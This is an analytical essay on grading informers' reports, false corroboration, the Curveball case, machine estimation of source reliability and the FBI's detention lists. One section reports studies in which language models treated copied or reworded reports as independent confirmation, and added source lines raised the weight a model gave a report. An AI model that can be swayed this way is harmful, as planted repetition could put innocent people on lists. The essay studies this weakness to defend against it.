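In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace published a study of how officers graded reports during an Army field exercise. By Samet's account, officers graded fewer than half of the reports. Of the grades they gave, 87% paired a letter with its matching number (A1, B2, C3 and so on through F6). A1 and B2 together made up 80% of the grades, and B2 alone 74%.

The 87% match rate is weaker evidence than it looks that officers ignored the rule about independence. Reliable sources tell the truth more often, so even an officer who judged the two scales separately would produce many matches. Many matches would also occur by chance. At least 74% of the letters were B and at least 74% of the numbers were 2, so an officer who picked letters and numbers independently at random in those proportions would have matched them at least 55% of the time.

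There is better evidence that the two judgements are linked. Of Samet's 37 captains, 24 said they could not truly make them independently. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 1978 suggesting that graders use the letter as a cue for the number, but not the reverse. If so, the number partly repeats the letter, and a reader may be wrong to treat an A1 as two separate good signs.

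The flood of B2s is the more serious problem for a list program. Suppose that half of 1,000 reports are true, and that officers give a B2 to 80% of the true ones and 68% of the false ones. That makes 400 + 340 = 740 B2s, the same share as in the field exercise. The chance that a B2 report is true is then

400 / 740 ≈ 54%,

against 50% before anyone looked at the grade. Samet's captains took a B2 to mean 81% on average. Better judgement by the graders could not have justified that figure, because with only 500 true reports to go round, at most 68% of the 740 could be true.

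Most reports in the actual exercise may have been true, in which case B2 was a fair description of most of them. The grade would still have been little help in finding the false ones. A program that admitted only reports graded B2 or better could truthfully have been described as having a quality threshold, but it would have let through at least 80% of all graded reports.

In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% of the time on the number. A flow diagram that led them through simple questions made no difference. The school's answers are the instructors' judgement, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. Agreement is unlikely to be much better in the field, where officers may have many reports to send in little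 time.

### How readers interpret the grades

Samet's captains were close to finishing the Army's career course for intelligence officers, and 21 of them had already used the scales at work. They attended two sessions two weeks apart. Samet dropped another 12 officers from the analysis because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results probably slightly overstate how well officers in general would do.

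In one task, a computer fault had supposedly erased either the letter or the number from each grade, and the captains had to estimate the missing part from the one that remained. Ten of the 37 treated the letter and number as unrelated and gave each of the six possible values an equal chance. The other 27 expected a B to come with a 2, a C with a 3 and so on. Samet classed the ten as following the manual strictly, but the 27 were closer to how officers in the field actually grade reports.

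The captains differed widely over what probabilities the grades meant. Depending on the officer, "fairly reliable" meant anything from 40% to 80%, "not usually reliable" from about 15% to 70%, and even "confirmed by other sources" ranged from 70% to 100%. They agreed much more about the order. When Samet compared how each pair of captains ranked the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, the average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The code is therefore reasonably good for deciding which of several leads to follow first, but much worse for deciding whether a person has crossed a threshold for going on a list, because that depends on the probability rather than the ranking.

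The captains gave more weight to the number than to the letter. One step down the number scale lowered their estimate of the chance that a report was true by about 15 percentage points, and one step down the letter scale lowered it by about 7. They gave an E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source, a 75% chance of being true, and an A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source, only 38%. Adding a matching letter to the number hardly changed their estimate, which was 79% for a 2 alone and 81% for a B2. When asked which they would keep if they could have only one, 35 of the 37 chose the number, on which Baker and Mace's students had disagreed with their instructors about half the time.

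Later researchers have asked whether one person gives the same grade the same meaning twice. Samet thought his captains were fairly consistent. But Kelly and colleagues describe a comparison that used his data to check the captains' choices between pairs of graded reports against the probabilities they assigned to the same grades. In about a third of cases, the probabilities were tied or contradicted the choice.

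Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, tested small groups of intelligence analysts, 57 people in all. The analysts' answers seemed steadier when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. This is to be expected, since a clash leaves the reader to decide whether to believe the letter or the number.

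Kelly and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then repeated the test with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Each person saw six grades with no report attached and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely information with each grade was to be accurate, how informative it would be and how likely they would be to use it. They answered the same questions again later in the session. The pattern changed, with both groups answering most consistently on grades with a moderate mismatch between letter and number, such as A3 or C1, and the analysts answering least consistently on grades where the two matched.

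Much of this depends on how the researchers scored a change of mind. The 2023 scoring rule tended to give lower errors to pairs of answers near the ends of the scale, where people put an A1 or an E5. The 2025 rule mildly penalises such answers instead. When Kelly and colleagues applied the new rule to the 2023 data, the advantage of matching grades disappeared there too. They also compared grades that people tend to place near the middle of the scale, where neither rule should matter much. Answers were significantly steadier for C3 than for E1, but not significantly steadier for C3 than for A5. Kelly and colleagues rightly call the evidence inconclusive. Their own finding that analysts were least steady on matching grades deserves the same suspicion as the 2023 result, because the 2025 rule also skews scores near the ends of the scale.

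Other results from the 2025 experiments don't depend on the scoring rule. Better letters and better numbers both raised every rating, among analysts and the public alike, so people with no training can follow the general idea. Kelly and colleagues found little sign, unlike Samet, that the number outweighed the letter when people judged accuracy, except that the analysts rated an E1 above an A5. They suggest that the results may differ because Samet attached the grades to a specific report, a warning that a camp would be attacked. When people judged trustworthiness instead, the letter usually counted for more. It seems that a small change in how an analyst understands the question can change which half of the grade matters.

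### New informers and reports that nobody checks

The reliability letter depends on a source's record, and a first-time informer has none, so the right grade is F. List programs attract such informers. A man who informs on his neighbour for a bounty may never report again, so his grade may stay at F. A defector can name dozens of people in his first week of interrogation, before anyone has checked anything he has said.

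It is unclear how much weight a reader should give a source graded F. In standard theory, a source who might be either good or bad deserves the same weight as a middling one. *Learning from Unknown Information Sources* reports a laboratory experiment in which people gave such sources less weight than that, especially when the news was good. Stock prices showed a similar pattern after earnings forecasts from analysts with no track record. How this applies to a list is unclear, since an accusation is bad news for the accused but may be good news for an officer who needs names. Samet worried instead that F and 6 let graders easily avoid difficult judgements. In the 1968 exercise, though, officers seldom wrote F6. All the matching grades below B2, including F6, together came to only 7%. An officer who wanted to avoid a difficult judgement could just as easily have written B2.

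An informer can move from F to a real letter only if somebody checks the reports. Suppose the informer has some fixed chance of being right, and the agency starts with no idea what it is, so that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If *k* of *n* checked reports prove true, the best estimate for the next report is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The number of reports the informer has filed doesn't appear in the formula. Here are three informers who have each filed 50.

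| Reports checked | Found true | Best estimate | Range with a 95% chance of containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 3% to 98% |
| 5 | 4 | 71% | 36% to 96% |
| 50 | 40 | 79% | 67% to 89% |

On average, Samet's captains took a D source to be right 36% of the time and an A source 86%. Five checks are therefore too few to distinguish a D source from an A source, even when four of them confirm the source's reports. An agency that has checked none of an informer's 50 reports has learned nothing from them about whether the informer tells the truth. But a thick file can easily look like a good record, and an officer who has worked with someone for years will be reluctant to write F.

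Names are also harder to check than most other things an informer might report. A patrol can walk to a bridge and see whether the guerrillas have blown it up, but membership of a secret organisation leaves much less visible evidence. If soldiers shoot the accused man, they may never find out whether he belonged. If they arrest him and he confesses under pressure, the informer's score goes up whether or not the confession is true. An agency that counts arrests as successes will therefore give its highest reliability grades to the informers who supply the most names.

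A source's good record on one subject may also be weak evidence of his reliability on another. An informer who is always right about roadblocks can still lie about a man who owes him money. Samet suggested that agencies might rate a source's reliability separately for each kind of information. This would help them account for the grudges behind so many denunciations, but the few checked reports would be divided among several ratings, making each one less certain.

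### A single probability

Samet concluded that the Army should replace the letter and number with a single figure, the probability that the report is true. The officer would estimate it from everything available: the source's record, supporting and contradicting reports from the same source and others, and the circumstances of time and place. Agencies would still maintain a reliability rating for each source, but mainly to manage their collection. If the officer knew only who had made the report, that rating would serve as the probability.

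This would remove the confusion about independence, and 70% means much the same thing in any language to everyone who understands probability. NATO analysts had made a similar case in 1970, adding that numbers would work with both paper procedures and future computer systems. The 37 captains were less sure, with 21 wanting a single scale and 16 opposed. The most popular design for a single scale combined numbers with words. Most of the captains blamed the code's problems on the officers who used it rather than on the scales.

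Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into broad bands like those behind common verbal expressions of probability, and the forecasts became less accurate. The finer distinctions therefore contained information, which is good evidence against the usual objection that, in general, a figure such as 70% is more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. But tournament questions have answers that everyone can eventually see, and a question such as whether a shopkeeper secretly worked for the guerrillas may never have one.

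Samet foresaw this difficulty. A probability is useful only if about 70% of the reports marked 70% turn out to be true, and he expected that getting officers to that standard would be very hard. He proposed training with feedback, which again requires somebody to find out which reports were true. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, and nearly four decades later the American intelligence agencies were still looking for better ways to express uncertainty.

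The best argument for keeping the code is that it grades the source separately from the claim. Suppose an analyst gives an accusation a 70% chance of being true, and a year later the informer turns out to be a fabricator. The 70% doesn't show how much the analyst relied on the informer's word, whereas a B2 at least shows that somebody trusted the source. If the entry also identifies the source, a clerk can find and downgrade every report from that person. At Guantánamo, a D or an E beside each statement from a doubtful informer would have recorded the analysts' doubts in the files of the men he accused.

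An agency could keep the source's identity and letter grade with every entry, add how many of the source's reports anyone has checked, and replace the number from 1 to 6 with a probability. The count of checked reports would probably help most, because it is easy to record and would show readers when a source had been graded B without any of its reports being checked. It would also embarrass a program that had checked very little, so such programs may resist it. If nobody checks the reports, officers could start writing "80%" out of habit, as they once did with "B2".

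## Corroboration: when several reports are really one

An agency that can't check an informer's report can still see whether anyone else has said the same thing. Two people with unrelated grudges are unlikely to name the same innocent man, so agreement between them is good evidence. The Phoenix program relied on this idea when it required three sources, or one irrefutable source, to mark someone "confirmed".

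Such a rule works only if the sources are independent, meaning that one person's lie or mistake could not have produced the other reports. This was hard to guarantee in Vietnam. Village, district and province chiefs often ran their own informer networks and kept their own records, according to Douglass, and some army units kept a card file alongside the official local list. An informer who sold the same story to a village chief and an American unit could look like two sources at the district office. Killings in the Phoenix database were also associated with suspects whom officers had identified from the "order of battle", a roster of the enemy's organisation. Analysts had compiled it from captured documents and defectors' statements, so an officer who found a name there might only have been rereading an old report.

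### What three reports are worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of an extra report. It is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report would be if the person were a member than if he were not. When reports are independent, their ratios multiply.

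Suppose that 1% of the people in a district are members, and that an informer's accusation is five times likelier against a member than against a non-member. Before anyone accuses him, a man's odds of being a member are 1 to 99. Three independent accusations make them

1/99 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/99,

which is a probability of about 56%. If all three are copies of one accusation, only one factor of 5 counts. The odds are then 5/99, or about 5%.

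A single "irrefutable" source would provide as much evidence as three such informers only if it were 125 times more likely to accuse a member than a non-member. The number of sources an agency needs also depends on the base rate. If one person in 1,000 is a member, three independent accusations raise the probability that the accused is a member to just 11%.

An officer rarely knows whether reports are copies, and even a small chance that they are matters a great deal. Suppose that each informer has a 10% chance of accusing any given member and a 2% chance of accusing any given non-member, which keeps the ratio at five. Three independent informers would all accuse the same non-member only 8 times in a million. Unless copying is extremely rare, an innocent man with three accusations is much more likely to be the victim of one false story that reached the agency through three channels.

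| Chance, before the reports arrive, that the three channels share one source | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that a man with three accusations is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 39 | 28% |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9% |
| 10% | 5.4 | 5% |
| 100% | 5 | 5% |

In 1975, Samet asked whether "confirmed by other sources" should always outrank "probably true", even when a few sources agree on something highly improbable. The table suggests it shouldn't. When several people make the same unlikely claim, their agreement is partly evidence that they got it from the same source.

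Many reports are only partly independent, as when three villagers watch the same stranger at the same market. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. If being right on one report has a correlation of 0.3 with being right on another, the three are worth 1.7 independent reports. At a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 1.3. An agency that counted every group of related reports as one would therefore lose some evidence, but much less than it would invent by counting them all in full.

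### Curveball

The best-documented case of false corroboration concerned weapons rather than people on a list. In 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer, whom the Americans code-named Curveball, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The service refused to let American officers question him but passed on what he said. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency sent out almost 100 reports from him. The branch saw itself as a conduit and left validating him to the analysts who read the reports. They could judge whether his story was plausible, but they had never met him.

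In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies declared with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. There were four sources, but nearly all the reporting came from Curveball, which a reader of the estimate could not have known. The other three had supplied one report each. The American military had already labelled one of them, whom an Iraqi exile group had put forward, a fabricator. Another, an asylum seeker like Curveball, contradicted his own story a year after the estimate.

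Some of the apparent support for Curveball didn't bear on his main claim. A CIA officer who doubted him argued in December 2002 that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described, and that he might have picked up other details from published material. An analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate and that another source backed them, and the analyst's view prevailed. But a liar who had worked in Iraq would also have described the buildings accurately, so that accuracy was weak evidence that the buildings held weapons.

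Curveball's claims also came back to the agencies looking like new evidence. After the invasion, American troops found two trailers, which the CIA cited as probable weapons plants. In photographs of them, Curveball picked out components like those he had described. The trailers had attracted attention because of his story, and they seemed to confirm it when he recognised them. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Some analysts working on Iraq's chemical weapons had also become more confident because their colleagues were so sure about the biological ones. Allied governments were sharing reports and conclusions without revealing their sources, so each could mistake the others' agreement for independent support.

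This is circular reporting, in which one original report reaches users through several channels and they count it as several. A claim that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger is an even simpler example. It rested mainly on three reports that a foreign service gave the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002, and the CIA eventually concluded that they were based on forged documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, spotted the forgery as soon as it saw the papers, one of which gave July 7, 2000, a Friday, as a Wednesday.

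Secrecy makes these mistakes hard to avoid. The CIA described informers vaguely in its reports to protect them, so analysts usually couldn't tell whether a series of reports came from one person or several. The agency introduced fuller descriptions in September 2004. A permanent code number for each informer would reveal less than a fuller description and still let analysts count sources, but allied services would have to use the same numbers, and they are often unwilling to share even that much.

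### After a source is discredited

If an informer's accusations turn out to be worthless, an officer should take his factor out of the calculation. In the worked example, removing one of three independent informers lowers the probability from 56% to 20%. If all three reports came from the discredited man, the probability falls back to 1%.

The Defense Intelligence Agency made it hard for analysts to make this correction for the exile group's source. It issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise that the report was his. His claim was back in use by July, and Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, repeated it to the UN Security Council in February 2003. An official who knew about the notice had attended the meetings to prepare the speech, but didn't realise that the claim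 came from that source.

Analysts had evidence against Curveball's reports and explained it away. In 2001 satellite photographs showed a wall across the path that the mobile plants supposedly used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to deceive them. After the war, investigators learned from Curveball's family, and later from travel records, that he had been out of Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a weapons site. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004, about seven months after its own investigators in Iraq had called them all false.

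Two experiments tested whether intelligence analysts revise a judgement when they learn something new about the reliability of their sources. In one, analysts worked with a few pieces of intelligence, and each source had one of two reliability values. The other used more sources and a five-point scale. Analysts were less likely to change their judgement significantly when they had a lot of information, possibly because they fell back on mental shortcuts. That would be a problem for list programs, whose files can be very long. But the experiments differed in the reliability scale as well as the amount of information, so the cause is uncertain. A smaller revision may also be correct, since losing one source out of twenty should matter less than losing one out of three.

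### Estimating reliability by machine

A computer can combine reports about thousands of people and estimate how reliable each source is at the same time, even if nobody has checked a single report. Most methods of this kind descend from one that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, using doctors' differing assessments of the same patients. Applied to a list, it works like this:

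1. Make a first guess about each person, usually by majority vote among the sources.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out how often each source recognises a member and how often it wrongly accuses a non-member.
3. Use those rates in Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each person is a member, so that better sources count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the figures stop changing.

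Suppose that Anh, Binh and Cuong each say whether each of 100 villagers is a member, and that 20 of them are. Anh is right 90% of the time, and Binh and Cuong 70%, for members and non-members alike. If their errors are independent, Anh will agree with the majority about 87% of the time, and Binh and Cuong about 79%. A first pass that scores sources by how often they agree with the majority therefore ranks them correctly, and further passes should widen the gap. Given their actual accuracy, an accusation from Anh multiplies the odds that a villager is a member by 9, while accusations from both Binh and Cuong multiply them by only 5.4.

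Now suppose that Cuong copies Binh, so the majority answer is always Binh's. Binh and Cuong score 100%, Anh scores 66%, and repeating the steps changes nothing, because the method treats whatever Binh says as the truth. The resulting list has 38 names, of whom 14 are members. Anh alone would have produced a list of 26 names, of whom 18 are members. The method gives the best informer the lowest score because he disagrees with two people who make the same mistakes.

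The method assumes that once you know whether a person is a member, the sources' errors are independent of each other. Informers can break that assumption without copying each other. Three honest villagers who believe the same false rumour will make the same mistake, and so will three analysts who learned from the same manual that a cheap watch is suspicious. The method measures how well each source fits the pattern of agreement, which matches reliability only when accuracy is the sources' only reason to agree.

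Informers' silence is also hard to interpret. Doctors who assess a patient give an answer, but an informer who never mentions a man may think he is innocent or may never have met him. A program that records silence as "not a member" will add thousands of answers that nobody gave, much as a file conversion did with the "confirmed" field in the Phoenix database.

### Finding the copies

Shared mistakes are the most useful sign of copying. Suppose two informers each have a 90% chance of giving a suspect's correct year of birth, and otherwise pick at random from 20 wrong years. If they are independent, they will give the same wrong year only once in 2,000 cases. If one copies the other, they will do so in one case in ten, 200 times as often. Agreement on the right year is almost no evidence of copying, since independent informers would usually agree on it too. Methods for merging conflicting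 databases infer dependence between sources from patterns in the data and give copied entries less weight. Clerks who tidy up misspelled names and odd dates before merging files may therefore be deleting the best evidence that two reports came from one person.

Computers can also compare the wording of reports. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets for passages with nearly the same text. They linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. They call this a lower bound because the sample left out many of the matching articles. Most of the links reflected news agency stories, shared ownership or syndication, but 27 of the 150 pairs in a labelled sample were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

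The detector caught 92% of reprints that the team had shortened and edited as a newspaper might. But when they had a language model rewrite 200 articles in its own words, keeping every fact, the detector caught none, and it did no better on rewrites by two other models. Informers' reports are more like the rewrites, since each officer writes up what he heard in his own way. Metales and colleagues had more success checking for new names, because a report that mentions no people or places beyond those in an earlier one probably adds nothing to it. This test separated machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but recognised only 17% of the real news stories that drew on a shared source.

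### How language models weigh reports

Language models can assess a person from prose reports, so researchers have begun to test whether the models detect when several reports are really one. Metales and colleagues showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, attributed to invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted as true.

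| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation, and a note saying where the reports came from had little effect. With ten copies, their acceptance fell to 44% and 50%, so they weren't simply counting copies. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it was apparently responding to the number of outlet names. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with the note. Without one, it accepted reworded copies as confirmation every time, and it still accepted 36% of the claims when a note said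 that the three versions were rewrites of one story.

Because the people were invented, the models could not tell from the reports which claims were false, so "unsure" was the sensible answer. They accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates. When "unsure" was an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of single reports, 41% of triple copies and none of the reworded ones.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that most models discounted exact repeats much more strongly than their response to single messages would predict. The results are compatible if models can spot identical text but struggle to recognise one story in three wordings, though that wouldn't explain Llama and phi4. The paper also found that a claimed origin changed how much weight models gave a message, even when nothing proved the claim, so anyone who can add a flattering source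 line to a report can raise its weight.

Repetition can also override a model's preference for one source over another. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or event, with each table attributed to an invented source. Most models preferred government offices and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice against one from a government office, all 13 models switched to the repeated version, and their answers moved by about 30 percentage points on average. The answers moved by 34 points when the two copies came from different users, but by only 6 when both users' names appeared above a single copy.

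A model that behaves this way errs in both directions. It counts one person's repeated story as support, and it gives little weight to a second witness whose name a clerk has added to an existing record. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) isolated a similar effect by keeping the content fixed and changing only how it was split into records. On a real list, such splits often depend on which office opened a file. The preference for official sources is also risky, because a government office's report may only repeat what one informer told that office.

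Asking a model which source it trusts is a poor way to check which one it will follow. In 38 of 195 comparisons, Schuster and colleagues found that a model's stated preference was significantly opposed to the one it showed when resolving a conflict between sources. Models that write out their reasoning seem better at keeping to their own judgements. *The SMeL Test* (2025) had models summarise documents of mixed quality and checked whether facts from the unreliable ones got into the summaries. No model consistently put trustworthy sources first, but reasoning models did much better than the rest, and the small reasoning model o3-mini beat the larger GPT-4o.

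Stating a source's reliability doesn't guarantee that a model will use that information correctly either. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models received a source's claim about how often something happened, along with the source's reliability, and then saw observations that contradicted the claim. A careful reader would give an unreliable source less weight from the start and abandon its claim as contrary evidence accumulated. Gemma-3-12B discounted the source but kept believing the claim. Qwen3-8B gave up the claim but had not discounted it at first, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither. These are small models, and larger ones may not make the same mistakes. But in a list program, a model that behaved like Gemma would correctly discount an informer with a low grade and still keep the people he falsely accused on the list after other evidence had discredited his story.

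Telling a model to count each source once can correct for copied reports, but it can also make the model's answers worse. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four newer models, using 2,976 small puzzles in which two sources made three reports each. The prompt stated how reliable and how closely related the reports were, so every puzzle had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly. When the reports from one source erred independently, the instruction worsened these two models' answers, typically by about 21 percentage points, because they had been almost exactly right before and now ignored good evidence. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction and improved slightly. Claude Haiku 5.5 became less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. The best models can evidently do this arithmetic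 when told how the reports are related, but an agency with a file of anonymous reports usually can't give them that information.

Removing copies before the model sees them avoids relying on its judgement. Metales and colleagues planted claims in 15,084 real news articles, grouped the articles that their detectors linked, and showed the model one from each group. For phi4, the share of lies accepted fell from around 60% to 9% when the lies spread by copying and 14% when they spread by rewriting. It was still 34% when the rewrites included invented details, as a second officer's write-up might if the informer embroidered his story. The filter also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by up to 10 percentage points for one model. It doesn't protect against people who agree on a lie beforehand and report it separately, which would have been easy for the South Vietnamese families who brought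 in fake defectors and split the reward.

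## Low thresholds: how the FBI's detention lists and police gang databases grew

After grading and combining the reports about a person, an officer still has to decide how much suspicion is enough to put that person on a list. If that threshold is low, the list can grow many times over without an order to add names. From 1939 until 1976, the FBI kept lists of people to arrest or watch in an emergency, and the lists grew and shrank as the Bureau changed the threshold. Police gang databases set their thresholds with written criteria or point systems.

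### When a name is worth listing

Let *p* be the probability that a person is a member of the organisation, *W* the cost of listing someone who isn't, and *M* the cost of missing someone who is. Listing the person has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and leaving the name off has an expected cost of *pM*. Listing is the cheaper choice when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

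The threshold for listing someone depends only on how bad the officer thinks one mistake is relative to the other. An officer who thinks both are equally bad should list people who are more likely than not to be members. If the officer thinks missing a member is 99 times worse than listing a non-member, the threshold falls to a 1% chance of membership, because 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01.

In the invented case below, an agency has files on 100 people who each have an 80% chance of being members, 500 people with a 20% chance and 5,000 with a 2% chance.

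| How many times worse a miss is | Threshold | People listed | Members among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 9 | 10% | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| 99 | 1% | 5,600 | 280 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% adds 5,000 people to the list, 4,900 of them innocent, even though the organisation has not grown and the officers' estimates are exactly right.

A low threshold can be reasonable if an entry only means that a clerk will look at a file again next year. *W* is then tiny, and a 1% chance of finding a bomber may be worth the clerk's time. The same threshold is much harder to defend if the police will arrest everyone on the list. An agency can therefore go wrong by choosing a threshold for a mild purpose and later using the list for a harsher one.

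It can also go wrong because the officer who decides isn't the one harmed by a wrong listing. After an attack, investigators search the files. If the attacker's name is there, they can usually find out who chose not to list him. An innocent person on a secret list may never learn of it, and has no easy way to prove innocence. The harm may come years later and from another agency, so the officer may never hear about it. *W* can therefore feel close to zero to the officer, whatever it is for the person listed.

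Past failures to flag people can influence officers for decades. Charles Brennan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence division in 1970 and 1971, told Senate investigators that he wanted records on people who joined the New Left, the radical student and antiwar movement, to avoid repeating an earlier failure. Some students had joined communist cells in the 1930s and later taken sensitive government jobs, and the government had no record of their past.

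### The custodial detention list

The fullest account of the FBI's lists is in the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). In September 1939, as war began in Europe, the Bureau told its field offices to report on people with German, Italian or Communist sympathies. Agents were to collect the subscription lists of German and Italian newspapers and identify the members of German and Italian societies, including purely social ones. That November the Bureau began listing people it thought would be a menace to the country if left free in wartime.

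Headquarters sorted the names into two danger classes. People in the first were to be interned as soon as war broke out with the government they supported. Those in the second were to be watched carefully, because their past showed "the possibility but not the probability" that they would act against the United States. The threshold for the second class was therefore below 50% by definition, though the consequence was also milder.

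By June 1940 the Bureau was calling this a "custodial detention" list. It included Communist candidates for public office, speakers at Communist rallies and every member of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Roger Baldwin, the director of the American Civil Liberties Union, was also on it, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Attorney General Biddle Orders FBI to End Detention List*.

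When the Justice Department wanted to check the names on the FBI's detention list, J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director, objected that this could expose his informers. He handed over the files only after five months of negotiation, and a special unit in the department began reviewing them in 1941. After the United States entered the war, the government used the detention program only against foreigners from enemy countries and never carried out its plans for citizens. The internment of 112,000 Japanese and Japanese Americans in 1942 was a separate Army-led decision, which the FBI opposed.

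In July 1943, Attorney General Francis Biddle ordered an end to the danger classifications. He wrote that no law authorised a detention list of citizens, and that the department's job was to investigate people who might have broken the law. He also called the system "inherently unreliable" because the evidence was inadequate, the standards for judging it were defective, and nobody could say how dangerous a person was without considering the time and circumstances.

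Biddle also tried to stop people from relying on the old classifications. In his memo, which the FBI later gave to the Senate, he told officials to put a copy of it in the file of every person with a classification and to stamp a warning on every card that showed one. Guantánamo's analysts had no such rule, and they left their doubts about an informer out of the files of the men he had accused.

On August 14 Hoover wrote to his field offices about Biddle's order and told them that the custodial detention cards would now be called "Security Index" cards. Agents were never to mention the index in their reports, and could discuss it outside the Bureau only with military and naval intelligence. The Attorney General apparently didn't know the list still existed.

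The index narrowed for a time. By April 1945 the Bureau was making cards only for the most important Communists, though many field offices had kept opening investigations of ordinary members after headquarters told them to investigate only key figures.

### The Security Index in the Cold War

Hoover told the Attorney General in March 1946 that he intended to list Communists who would be dangerous if relations with the Soviet Union broke down. By 1948 the Justice Department had prepared secret plans, known as the Portfolio, for mass arrests and was receiving the names. According to GAO's *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1976), an FBI official who reviewed the files could not find out why the department had reversed Biddle's position.

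In 1949 Hoover described the criteria. A person had to be dangerous or "potentially dangerous" in an emergency, which the FBI judged by a two-part test. The first part was membership, affiliation or activity that indicated sympathy with the Communist Party, a similar group or the Nationalist Party of Puerto Rico. The second was at least one of activity in the organisation, training in it, an influential position in a mass organisation, a job in a vital industry, or the potential for spying or sabotage. Anyone who did much in the party would have met both parts, even with no sign that they were planning a crime.

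| Date | Names | Change in criteria or practice |
|---|---|---|
| July 1950 | 11,930 | Criteria of 1949 |
| January 1951 | 13,901 | All active Communist Party members added after the Korean War began |
| May 1951 | 15,390 | |
| November 1952 | 19,577 | Justice Department accepts the FBI's criteria |
| December 1954 | 26,174 | |
| October 1955 | About 12,900 | FBI tightens the criteria |
| Mid-1959 | 11,982 | |
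| February 1969 | About 10,200 | |
| January 1972 | About 13,000 | Administrative Index replaces the Security Index |
| November 1975 | 1,250 | Only people "currently dangerous" |

The list more than doubled between 1950 and 1954. Part of the increase came from the decision to add all active Communist Party members, so not all of it was list inflation. But the Church Committee describes the party as declining in the 1950s, so growth in the number of Communists is unlikely to explain the rest.

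The Bureau was also slow to remove anyone. In 1951 it told the Justice Department that it was keeping people it had listed years before, even though it had no recent evidence against them. It argued that nothing showed they had changed their minds, and that the party was known to use "sleepers", members who stayed inactive until needed. On that reasoning, years of inactivity couldn't lower the probability that someone was dangerous.

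Congress had set a much higher threshold. The Emergency Detention Act of 1950 allowed the government, in an emergency, to detain a person if there was reasonable ground to believe they would "probably" commit or conspire to commit espionage or sabotage. "Probably" suggests a threshold of about 50%, and the act also required hearings and allowed appeals to the courts. Attorney General J. Howard McGrath told Hoover to ignore the act. In December 1950 the Justice Department, which lacked the staff to review the names, said everyone on the index should be subject to immediate arrest, "resolving any possible doubtful cases in favor of the Government".

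In a 1952 memo, the FBI compared the act with the Portfolio. The act required individual arrest warrants based on probable cause and a preliminary hearing within 48 hours of arrest or as soon as possible after that. Under the Portfolio, a single warrant covered everyone on the index, hearings could wait 45 days, and the only appeal was to the President. The FBI warned that following the act would mean dropping many people from the index. That November, Attorney General James McGranery approved the FBI's criteria and the Portfolio. His approval meant that the people Hoover had listed as "potentially dangerous" could be arrested en masse without a court first checking the names.

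### When the FBI raised its own threshold

The index halved in 1955, when the FBI itself tightened the criteria. The Justice Department was not reviewing every case, and the Bureau wanted to "minimize the inevitable criticism" of its role as both investigator and judge. Bureau officials had already asked the department in 1951 to review each name, partly so that nobody could accuse the Bureau of "Police State tactics". They also gave special review to prominent people, whose arrest "might cause the Bureau some embarrassment". In the formula, *W* rose when the FBI expected to bear part of it.

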